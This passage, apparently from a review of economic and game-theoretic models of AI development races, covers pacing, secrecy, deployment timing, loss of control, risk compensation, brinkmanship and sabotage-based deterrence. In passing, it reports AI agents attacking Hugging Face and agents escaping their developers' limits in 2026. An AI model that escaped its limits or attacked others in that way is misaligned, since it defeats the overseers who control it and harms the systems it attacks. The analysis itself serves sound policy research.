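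In the middle range, a grim trigger, in which a firm races forever once its rival does, also sustains pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to a permanent race. The repeated RAND game gives almost the same answer if rivals see a rush and respond quickly, because a firm then gains almost nothing by rushing first. Fast observation does not, however, make firms want a slower race.

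That limit matters because a disaster in this model costs the firms only their profits, however much it harms the public. With a risk of 3 per cent a year, both firms are better off racing, so better monitoring would not slow them down.

### Why a leader may wait for its rival

When pacing is stable, the follower still rushes until it catches up, since its progress adds no danger while it is behind. The leader may slow down or even pause to let this happen, because once the firms are level they can pace together and never face a disaster. If the danger is great enough, half of a safe market is worth more to the leader than rushing to keep most of a market that may soon disappear.

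A leader whose capability is already above the safety threshold won't pause indefinitely, because it gives up growth while the danger remains until safety knowledge catches up. In the ten-year example, two firms level with each other and facing a constant risk of 9 per cent a year would pause only if safety knowledge could catch up within about 15 months. At 20 per cent a year, they would wait up to 33 months. If safety knowledge were further behind than that, they would rush until disaster struck. This is a reason to start pacing early, because firms that would have kept to a safe pace may find it unprofitable to return to one after exceeding it.

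Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms have to slow down less. If the speed of safety research, g, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant risk of 4.5 per cent a year, firms would always rush if g were 0.5, but perpetual rushing would not be stable if g were 0.8.

Faster safety research also has an opposite effect, because it keeps the gap smaller and so makes rushing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong, as long as each widening of the gap adds no more danger than the one before. But when danger rises in proportion to the gap, some races remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

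Patience helps because the danger is greatest late in a race, when the gap is widest, and a patient firm gives more weight to later outcomes. If the danger is the same at every gap, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, during which a firm cannot see its rival's latest model. A firm that secretly rushes gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then rush too, but it can go no faster than the first firm, so it never catches up.

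Pacing collapses when the lag exceeds a critical value, L*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. These values follow from the formula for the ten-year example, which assumes a constant risk once capability exceeds safety knowledge.

| Risk of disaster per year | Longest lag at which firms still pace |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
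| 10% or more | Any lag |

With a lag of 6.1 years, the cheating firm's profits would be 36 per cent higher than if the firms were level, for as long as both survived, which is just enough to make up for the risk. The lags seem long because the example describes a slow industry. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, each lag would be a tenth as long. Firms would then have to reveal their models within about a month at the lowest level of danger in the table that allows any lag.

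The calculation probably understates the harm from secrecy, because this version of the model assumes that an AI system produces no profit and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so hidden systems can also be dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could work inside each company and track what it is developing. Even a firm with no intention of cheating would benefit, because it could pace its development without fearing that its rival was cheating.

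### Waiting for the other side to stop

Seeing a rival's moves sooner does not always help when rivals distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each rush until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. Danger arises only while the leading firm is advancing, so if both stop, they can safely keep the profits they have. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, with no competitor left to outrun, will stop too.

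Delay weakens this reasoning. Until its rival learns that it has stopped, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes stable, and disaster is then certain. With a shorter delay, the firms eventually stop, but later than they should, because each would prefer the other to stop first. The expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

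Each firm may suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. In the paper's numerical example, racing is extremely dangerous, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year if the unit of time is a year. Stopping together is worth about eight times as much as racing forever. The table shows what happens when both firms are willing to stop but each sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is.

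| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| 7 to 28 months | Both race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Both stop at once, but some risk of an endless race remains |

A firm has two ways to cooperate. It can stop without knowing what its rival will do, or keep rushing until it hears that the rival has stopped. When news is slow, waiting to hear is long and dangerous, so a firm may prefer to stop immediately if it expects a willing rival to do the same. When news is moderately fast, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. When news is very fast, stopping first becomes attractive because a willing rival will soon follow.

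This reversal occurs only when a firm sees roughly a 7 to 12 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With a little more trust, stopping is possible at any delay. Below about 5 per cent, even instant news would not persuade a firm to stop. Governments that plan to monitor an AI agreement may therefore need to build some trust before monitoring can help.

Fudenberg and Koh also mention a case in which a larger danger makes restraint less likely. If stopping leaves a permanent risk of disaster in place, a firm should stop only when the proportional gain in profits from further progress is below

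(increase in risk from further progress)/(discount rate + existing risk).

Suppose another step would raise profits by 30 per cent and add 10 percentage points to the annual risk, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If the existing risk is 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.2, or 50 per cent, and the firm stops. If the existing risk is 90 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.1/1, or 10 per cent, and the firm carries on because it has little expected future profit to lose.

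### Knowing how close the race is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capability can make a race more dangerous. Teams set their safety levels only once, so they cannot watch a rival cut corners and respond.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases in a two-state version of this model: neither state knows any capabilities, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The table applies their formulas to rivals with an enmity of 0.9, assuming the higher score always wins. As before, µ is the maximum capability.

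| What each state knows | Risk of disaster if µ = 1 | Risk of disaster if µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 44% | 0% |
| Only its own | 65% | 13% |
| Both capabilities | 63% | 27% |

The race is safest when states don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a state that might turn out to be far ahead or far behind has less reason to gamble on a small cut in safety. Once each state knows its own capability, a weak one knows it can win only by taking large risks, and it sometimes does win because its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is then the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.11 and has an 89 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the gap is 0.9 or more, it chooses complete safety.

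When µ is 3, races between two weak states are rare but close races are still fairly common, so publishing both states' capabilities doubles the risk. When µ is 1, weak winners are common enough that publishing both capabilities slightly reduces the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then add luck to the model. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting safety to get narrowly ahead. Rivals that know they are close respond to this more strongly than rivals that have to guess. In their example, publishing capabilities adds to the danger only if a lead of 0.1 in score gives a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning. If luck matters enough to push the chance below that, publication makes the race safer.

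Luck may matter less as a technology gets closer to completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to get it sooner. If AI follows the same course, publishing capabilities could help early in the race but do harm near the end.

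Other cases from the Cold War show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Secrecy made that race worse, but the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 also led the United States to speed up its satellite programme, and it put a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

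These findings are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's argument for transparency. Learning that a rival is close can tempt a firm to rush, whereas seeing whether the rival is keeping to an agreed pace gives both firms a reason to hold back. An inspector who visits a laboratory will probably learn both how capable its models are and whether it has broken the agreement. It may therefore be safer for inspectors to announce only whether each firm is complying, at least when a small lead could decide the race. But rivals would then have to trust the inspectors' verdict without seeing the evidence.

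### Learning from a rival's deployment

A developer can also learn whether a technology is safe by watching a rival deploy it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals to everyone whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Private tests never reject a safe system, but they may miss an unsafe one. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows.

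Suppose two firms' systems each have a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, and are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. In each of two periods, a firm that serves the whole market earns 1 if its system is safe and loses 3 in liability if the system is unsafe. If private tests are perfect and the first firm to deploy keeps 70 per cent of the market, the payoffs are as follows.

| Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2 waits | Firm 2 deploys |
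|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 waits** | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| **Firm 1 deploys** | 0.29 | 0.25 |

This game is a stag hunt. Both firms would do best if both tested before deploying, but each will deploy untested AI if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this result to the fear of missing out. If the first firm to deploy kept 80 per cent of the market instead, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would deploy immediately.

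Now suppose the first firm keeps only 60 per cent of the market and private tests catch 86 per cent of unsafe systems.

| Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2 waits | Firm 2 deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 waits** | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| **Firm 1 deploys** | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Waiting is now best whatever the rival does, because a firm that waits can learn from its rival's deployment without risking liability. Both firms therefore wait, although each would earn more if both deployed. Competition can thus lead firms to deploy too slowly as well as too quickly, at least from their own point of view.

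When rival firms' AI systems are similar, a firm can learn more from its rival's experience, which encourages waiting. But similarity also makes it more likely that both systems turn out to be safe, and the first firm's larger market share matters only in that case. Choi and colleagues find that, overall, similarity makes premature deployment more likely.

The firms' ideal timing can still be too early for the public, which bears whatever harm their liability does not cover. Choi and colleagues find that when that harm is large, society usually does best if neither firm deploys before testing. Their model also assumes that an unsafe system does damage only in the period in which a firm deploys it. That is reasonable for a faulty product. But if the first failure were a catastrophe that ended the market, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firm that had waited could not use what it had learned.

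## Loss of control and the value of winning

A developer that loses control of its AI also loses what it was racing for, because it has nothing left to sell or use. After an ordinary accident, such as a fire in a data centre, a company pays for the damage but keeps its lead and its product. A developer that rushes therefore makes a catastrophe more likely and also reduces the chance that winning will be worth anything.

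### A prize the winner may not keep

If coming second is worth nothing, a developer's expected payoff is

(chance of winning × chance of keeping control × prize) − (chance that the winner loses control × loss).

The second term covers a loss of control by either side. In this invented example, the prize is 100, a loss of control reduces the developer's payoff by 100, and a rival that wins keeps control of its AI 80 per cent of the time.

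| | Careful developer | Fast developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of keeping control after winning | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of winning and keeping control | 45% | 42% |
| Chance that the winner, whoever it is, loses control | 15% | 34% |
| Expected payoff if the winner keeps the prize after an accident | 35 | 36 |
| Expected payoff if losing control removes the prize | 30 | 8 |

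The fast developer is 1.4 times as likely to win as the careful one, but the careful one is 1.5 times as likely to keep control of what it wins. The fast developer's expected prize is therefore lower, even before counting any harm from a catastrophic accident. Speed would be slightly better if the winner kept the prize after such an accident.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues includes this effect, and in the version of their formula that Bova and colleagues use, a disaster wipes out the loser's share too. In the RAND model, by contrast, the country that comes first collects its full prize whatever happens.

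The RAND example can be changed so that a rushing winner may lose control of its AI, in which case neither country gets a prize. With prizes of 100 and 40, a country that rushes alone wins 80 per cent of the time. If r is the chance that a rushing winner loses control, rushing alone is worth 80(1 − r) + 8, where 8 is the country's expected payoff from coming second. Mutual restraint is worth 70, so it is stable if r is above 22.5 per cent, a threshold that falls if the uncontrolled AI does further harm.

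| Further loss to each country | Restrain against a restrained rival if r is above | Restrain against a rushing rival if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 8% |

Unlike the original RAND model, this version has a threshold past which a country does better to hold back even if its rival rushes, because a careful country that wins anyway prevents the catastrophe.

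### A race that defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that if superintelligence would bring the decisive military advantage countries are racing for, loss of control becomes both more likely and more harmful. Katzke and Futerman ask only what follows if the racers are right about that advantage, and take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

For one country to gain such an advantage, its AI would have to improve very quickly. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up by building or stealing similar systems, or would interfere before the leader got too far ahead. But progress too fast for rivals would probably also be too fast for the leader's own safety researchers. Methods that controlled one system might fail on a far more capable successor, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. A race makes this worse by moving people and money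 from safety to speed.

To benefit from winning, a state must avoid not only loss of control but also the other two dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe, a war over the project and a seizure of power at home. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of avoiding them all. A seizure of power matters especially to a state that races to protect democracy, since it could end the state's own democracy even if the state won.

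Leopold Aschenbrenner sees a large lead as the solution, because the leader could use part of it to make the AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan assumes both that China would not start a war to stop an American lead from growing and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival that expected to win might not interfere with the project, but the race would then be too close for anyone to have time to spare for safety.

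### Whether winning brings a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman grant that the first country to build AGI would be able to dominate the others, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29, so the first country to build AGI would also need a large lead.

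They give several reasons why a large lead would be hard to get:

- Military strength depends partly on making large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been slow.
- Followers can learn from the leader's models, for example by training their own on its outputs, so catching up may be easier than moving ahead.
- AI companies cannot yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. On a five-level scale of security, companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025.

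These obstacles might disappear if AI began to improve itself rapidly. But domination also requires that somebody remains in control of the AI, and rapid self-improvement makes that less likely. Suppose rapid self-improvement raised a country's chance of an overwhelming lead from 20 to 60 per cent, but cut its chance of keeping control from 90 to 25 per cent. Its chance of having both would fall from 18 to 15 per cent.

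Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of a race in two steps. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| What happens | Payoff according to supporters of racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, a country no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival, but it should still race if its rival does. The revision may be too cautious, because it lowers the value of winning without making defeat less bad. If a narrow victory doesn't let the winner dominate, coming second should be worth more than 0. If coming second were worth more than 1, restraint would be better even against a racing rival.

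The two papers are hard to combine into a single case against racing. Both the value of winning and the risk of a sudden loss of control are lower if progress is gradual than if it is explosive. Racing is a bad choice in both situations only if the overall danger is still large compared with the value of winning when progress is gradual. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is, because misuse, war and a slow transfer of power to machines could all cause a catastrophe without a sudden leap in capability.

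### A small chance against none

A supporter of racing can reply that if a rival will build superintelligence anyway, even a small chance of controlling the outcome is better than none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

The reply is correct if the rival's AI would be equally dangerous with or without a race. But suppose a rival building alone would keep control of its AI half the time, while the winner of a race would keep control only 30 per cent of the time. By racing, a state with an even chance of winning would raise its chance of a controlled victory from zero to 15 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence from 50 to 70 per cent.

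The state should race only if

0.15 × (value of victory over defeat) > 0.20 × (harm of catastrophe beyond defeat).

If a player considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, the right-hand side is zero and the player races. If the player considers the gap between defeat and catastrophe more than three quarters as large as the gap between victory and defeat, it should stay out.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, still considers it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence.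 The argument that a rival will race anyway is therefore strongest when a government has good evidence of the rival's plans, and weaker when it merely assumes the worst.

### Whether safer technology slows the race

If rushing is unattractive because the winner may lose control, better safety technology makes rushing more attractive. People who face less danger often take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. Suppose a discovery cuts the risk of losing control of an AI system from 10 to 5 per cent. If developers respond by building a more powerful system with a risk of 8 per cent, they have given up three fifths of the gain in safety.

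Competition strengthens this effect, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive model of the trade-off between safety and performance. A developer that doesn't use a safety discovery to go faster may lose to one that does. But a developer already working at the limit of what is technically possible cannot easily build anything more powerful, so a safety improvement reduces the risk, and safety research may therefore help most when developers care least about safety.

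In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when safety research could increase total risk. In their model, two states can each deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Knowledge has three levels, and each state has a chance of moving up a level in every period. At level 1, a state has only one version to deploy. At level 2, it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is as risky as the level 1 version, or a weaker version it understands better. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

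In the model, a disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Without a disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. Enmity is below 1 by assumption, so both states consider a disaster worse than defeat.

In the main example, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and its rival is at level 1. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The table shows what happens as the most powerful version becomes safer. The total risks are for the safest stable outcome and follow from the model's assumptions.

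| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, but use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version immediately | 17% |
| 5% | Both use their most powerful version immediately | 5.3% |

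When the risk of the most powerful version falls from 18 to 16 per cent, the laggard decides it is worth deploying, and the leader responds by using its own most powerful version. Total risk nearly doubles from its starting point of 9.4 per cent, and falls below that level only if researchers bring the risk of the most powerful version below about 9 per cent. A small safety improvement therefore raises total risk when it leads a state to use technology it had avoided, but lowers it when states are already using their most powerful technology.

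Lower enmity never increases the total risk in this model. Two states at level 2 that both wait are equally likely to lose, so each expects −e/2. If the weaker version has a chance w of settling the race and a chance d of causing a disaster, a state gains by deploying it early only if

ew/2 > d.

When w is 50 per cent, d is 5 per cent and the most powerful version has an 18 per cent risk, enmity below 0.2 leads both states to wait until one has mastered the technology, so there is no disaster. Higher enmity makes states more reckless even before a safety improvement, so the improvement is less likely to backfire.

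A laggard is most dangerous when it is hostile and has technology good enough to win. It may then gamble on a version it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues compare a capable laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it usually waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

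Safer AI can also backfire when developers choose their level of risk on a continuous scale. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) models two teams that choose how much AI to use. Each unit of AI makes people richer but reduces everyone's chance of survival, and the loser gets a fixed share of the winner's consumption. The payoff is people's satisfaction from consumption multiplied by the chance of survival, so winning is worth nothing if a catastrophe occurs.

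The leading team uses just enough AI to make its rival give up, which happens once people are so rich that extra consumption isn't worth the extra risk of overtaking. If AI is safer, overtaking is less risky, so the leader has to use more AI to make its rival give up. In this table the loser gets 70 per cent of the winner's consumption, and the leader starts 1.8 units ahead. The figures follow from Currie's formulas, in which the payoff without any AI is 6.

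| Danger per unit of AI | Units the leader uses | Chance of survival | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8 | 79% | 5.4 |
| 2% | 41 | 44% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 140 | 25% | 4.9 |

In all three rows, the winner would have been better off if nobody had used AI. A larger lead helps. With a danger of 1 per cent, doubling the lead to 3.6 units reduces AI use to about 40 and raises the chance of survival to about 67 per cent. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead, as long as the leader can get one without rushing.

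Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk very unlikely in practice, because the discovery would have to make AI safer at every level of performance. Both reversals above depend on a similar assumption. A method that works only on today's systems gives developers less reason to build stronger ones. Losing part of the safety benefit therefore seems a more realistic concern than a rise in total risk.

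Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings about dangerous weapons until the findings are good enough to reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also make less powerful versions safer, which would give states a reason to choose them instead. Their example is autonomous weapons, which major powers had held off fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to field.

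Safety research has a better effect when developers are already pacing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it lets them speed up without adding danger. An agreement to pace would therefore make developers less likely to respond to new safety methods by taking new risks.

### How models represent loss of control

Recent models represent loss of control in three main ways, which lead to different advice.

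| How the model represents it | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A single loss with a given expected cost | RAND, Roussel and colleagues | Restraint depends on how large the loss is compared with the prize |
| A hazard that builds up over time | Fudenberg and Koh, Gan | The date and length of a slowdown matter |
| A chance that falls as knowledge grows | Tan, Stafford and colleagues | Waiting makes the winner's AI safer, and pre-emption cuts that time short |

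Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a later AGI might be unsafe even if the first is safe, so a country that wins the race could face the risk of losing control repeatedly. With a 3 per cent chance of losing control each year, it would have only a 54 per cent chance of still being in control after 20 years. A model that counts the risk only once is the easiest to analyse, but it would then overstate the value of winning.

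Risk that builds up over time can also favour speed. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, a dangerous period of five years has a 39 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A race that halves this period reduces the total risk if it less than doubles the annual hazard. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a related case for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. Her argument is about conflict, though, and shortening that period would not make the AI easier to control.

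A race does the most harm if control depends on research, because a developer that moves twice as fast has half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research aims to find out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. The three forms can all be partly right, since a developer could need time to make a system safe, face a continuing hazard while running it, and lose everything in a single failure.

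### What estimates of the risk can settle

Papers from 2026 still take their figures mostly from older surveys, scenarios and assumptions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Roussel and colleagues assume 15 per cent, and also cite earlier surveys that put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. Gan assumes 75 per cent, and Currie takes 1 per cent per unit of AI use from an earlier economic model.

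These numbers measure different things. AI could seek power without escaping control, and people could cause a bad outcome by misusing it. The surveys also do not separate the risk of rushing from the risk of restraint. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' limits show that partial losses of control happen, but not how often one would become permanent.

In the adjusted RAND example, the available estimates of the risk are too far apart to determine which game the countries are playing. With a further loss of 100, a 5 per cent risk makes both countries rush, a 15 per cent risk produces a stag hunt, and a 75 per cent risk makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. The outcome also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. At a 15 per cent risk, the countries rush if the further loss is zero and restrain themselves if it is 1,000. Predicting what a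 government will do would require knowing the figures its leaders believe, which surveys of researchers do not measure.

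## Accidental escalation between rivals

Abraham and colleagues include war between great powers among the dangers combined in their shared catastrophe cost, c, and most other race models treat it similarly. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it treats war like a laboratory accident that a country can avoid by being careful. A rival that misjudges a careful country's progress may still attack it. A government may also risk war to prevent some other catastrophe, so reducing one of the dangers that a model adds together can increase another.

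AI could lead rivals into war in at least three ways. Military systems already in use could raise false alarms, or react to one another faster than people can intervene. A government could wrongly conclude that its rival was about to build superintelligence, or correctly conclude this and attack to prevent it. Such an attack would be deliberate, but it might grow into a war that neither side had chosen.

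### False alarms and machine speed

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms of nuclear attack. Stafford and colleagues worry that an AI system analysing intelligence could make a similar mistake and recommend striking first. If both sides relied on such systems, the systems could also trigger each other. Some researchers call this a "flash war", after the sudden market crashes that automated trading has caused.

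Speed matters because people need time to catch a mistake. Suppose that in a 30-day crisis, each side's system has a 1 per cent chance per day of raising a false alarm that would start a war if nobody caught it. If officers on both sides catch 90 per cent of these alarms, the chance of war is about 6 per cent. If they have so little time that they catch only half, the chance is 26 per cent. If only one side keeps the slower checks, the chance is about 17 per cent.

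One side's restraint therefore reduces this danger even if its rival carries on, whereas in the RAND model one side's rushing is enough to impose the full cost. False alarms could start a war even if nobody were racing to build AGI, so a slower race would not eliminate them, but a race can make them more likely. New military systems tend to make the most errors just after they are introduced, and a state in a hurry may field them before finding those errors.

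States accept such risks because speed can win battles. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they lost contact with him. He did so knowing that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war.

### Brinkmanship

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why governments sometimes make a crisis more dangerous on purpose. A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can credibly take steps that might lead to war by accident, such as moving its forces close to the enemy's. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Neither side wants war, but each may accept some risk of it, hoping the other will back down first.

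From the late 1980s, the political scientist Robert Powell developed formal models of such crises as contests over who will accept more risk. Suppose a state would lose 40 units by backing down and 400 in a war. It would accept a risk of war of up to 10 per cent if that were sure to make its rival back down. If it would lose 4,000 in a war, its limit would be 1 per cent. The danger comes from uncertainty about how much risk the other side will accept. If both sides knew each other's limits, the state with the lower one would back down at once.

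A version simpler than Powell's shows how the cost of war affects the risk. Two equal states stay in a crisis until one backs down or an accident starts a war. By holding on a moment longer, a state saves 40 if its rival backs down in that moment, but loses a further 360 if war breaks out. Holding on is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is at least nine times as likely to back down as war is to start. If the two states behave alike, each is exactly nine times as likely to back down in equilibrium. The odds are then 18 to 1 that somebody gives way before a war, and the chance of war is 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent. In general it is

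L/(2w − L),

where L is the cost of backing down and w the cost of war. If war costs 4,000 instead of 400, its chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. A war ten times as bad is about a tenth as likely, so each state's expected loss from it stays at roughly 20. Fear of war restrains these states, unlike the shared catastrophe in Tan's model, because a state can escape the danger by backing down.

This calculation assumes that both governments know how easily an accident could start a war. If automated weapons tripled that risk and neither government noticed, they would back down no sooner, and the chance of war would rise from 5 to 14 per cent. If both noticed, they would back down three times as quickly, and the chance of war would stay at 5 per cent.

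A government might automate its forces to make its threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

### Attacking a rival before it finishes

Fear of an AI catastrophe can make a state more willing to risk war. Suppose that a rival's success would cost a state 40 in lost position and bring a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs it 500. The expected cost is 40 + 50 = 90. Sabotaging the rival's project would cost 20 and bring a 20 per cent chance of war. If sabotage is certain to work, it pays when

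20 + 0.2 × (cost of war) < 90,

or when war costs less than 350. If the catastrophe would cost 2,000, the rival's success has an expected cost of 240, and sabotage pays as long as war costs less than 1,100. (If sabotage had only an even chance of working, these limits would fall to 125 and 500.)

Fear of catastrophe therefore gives a state a strong reason both to avoid building equally dangerous AI itself and to stop a less fearful rival. A state that would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe has an expected loss of 200 if either side builds such AI.

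The brinkmanship formula gives a similar result. Suppose the loss from war is 4,000, and each side would lose as much by backing down as the state in this example would lose if its rival succeeded. If the loss from the AI catastrophe then rises from 500 to 2,000, the chance of war rises from 1.1 to 3.1 per cent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this incentive to attack into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would hold back. Sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and the corruption of AI models, and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default.

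In race models, the threat of war works like a penalty on rushing, except that a rival imposes it. In the RAND example, rushing has a payoff of 18 before any penalties. A 20 per cent chance of a war that lowers the payoff by 100 would cancel that gain, even if the AI itself posed no danger.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) commented on the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. One of their objections is that a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by being sabotaged, because its project ends either way. Suppose that finishing is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. If sabotage does no other harm, racing is worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state races. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to do further harm worth at least 25, which could require attacks severe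 enough to provoke a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that rivals are likely to attack such projects with or without MAIM, so it is better to agree in advance on a graduated set of responses, on inspections and on what would provoke an attack.

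This is a reasonable defence of talks and inspections, but a weaker defence of the threat itself. A laboratory that protects its models from thieves also makes them harder to sabotage, so a rival could mistake ordinary security for preparation to race. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that some protective measures could look like a drastic escalation.

Deterrence also requires a point at which a rival can still intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* places that point at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without people. David Abecassis objects that this stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would last months to years in most projections, and that inspections could make limits at an earlier stage enforceable.

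MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with an earlier proposal to enforce an international agreement by destroying rogue data centres. That proposal assumed that outsiders could detect when AI development reached a certain level, and that stopping it at that level would prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM seems to rely on the same assumption. Peter Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, each side has less reason to attack, because its rival's success would do it less harm.

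### Misreading a rival's progress

A state's incentive to sabotage its rival depends on how close to success it believes the rival is. Suppose war would cost 700, so sabotage has an expected cost of 20 + 140 = 160. If the rival is not close to success, sabotage achieves nothing. The table shows how sure a state must be that its rival is close before it resorts to sabotage.

| Loss in an AI catastrophe | Expected cost of the rival's success | Attack if the chance that the rival is about to succeed is above |
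|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90 | Never |
| 2,000 | 240 | 67% |
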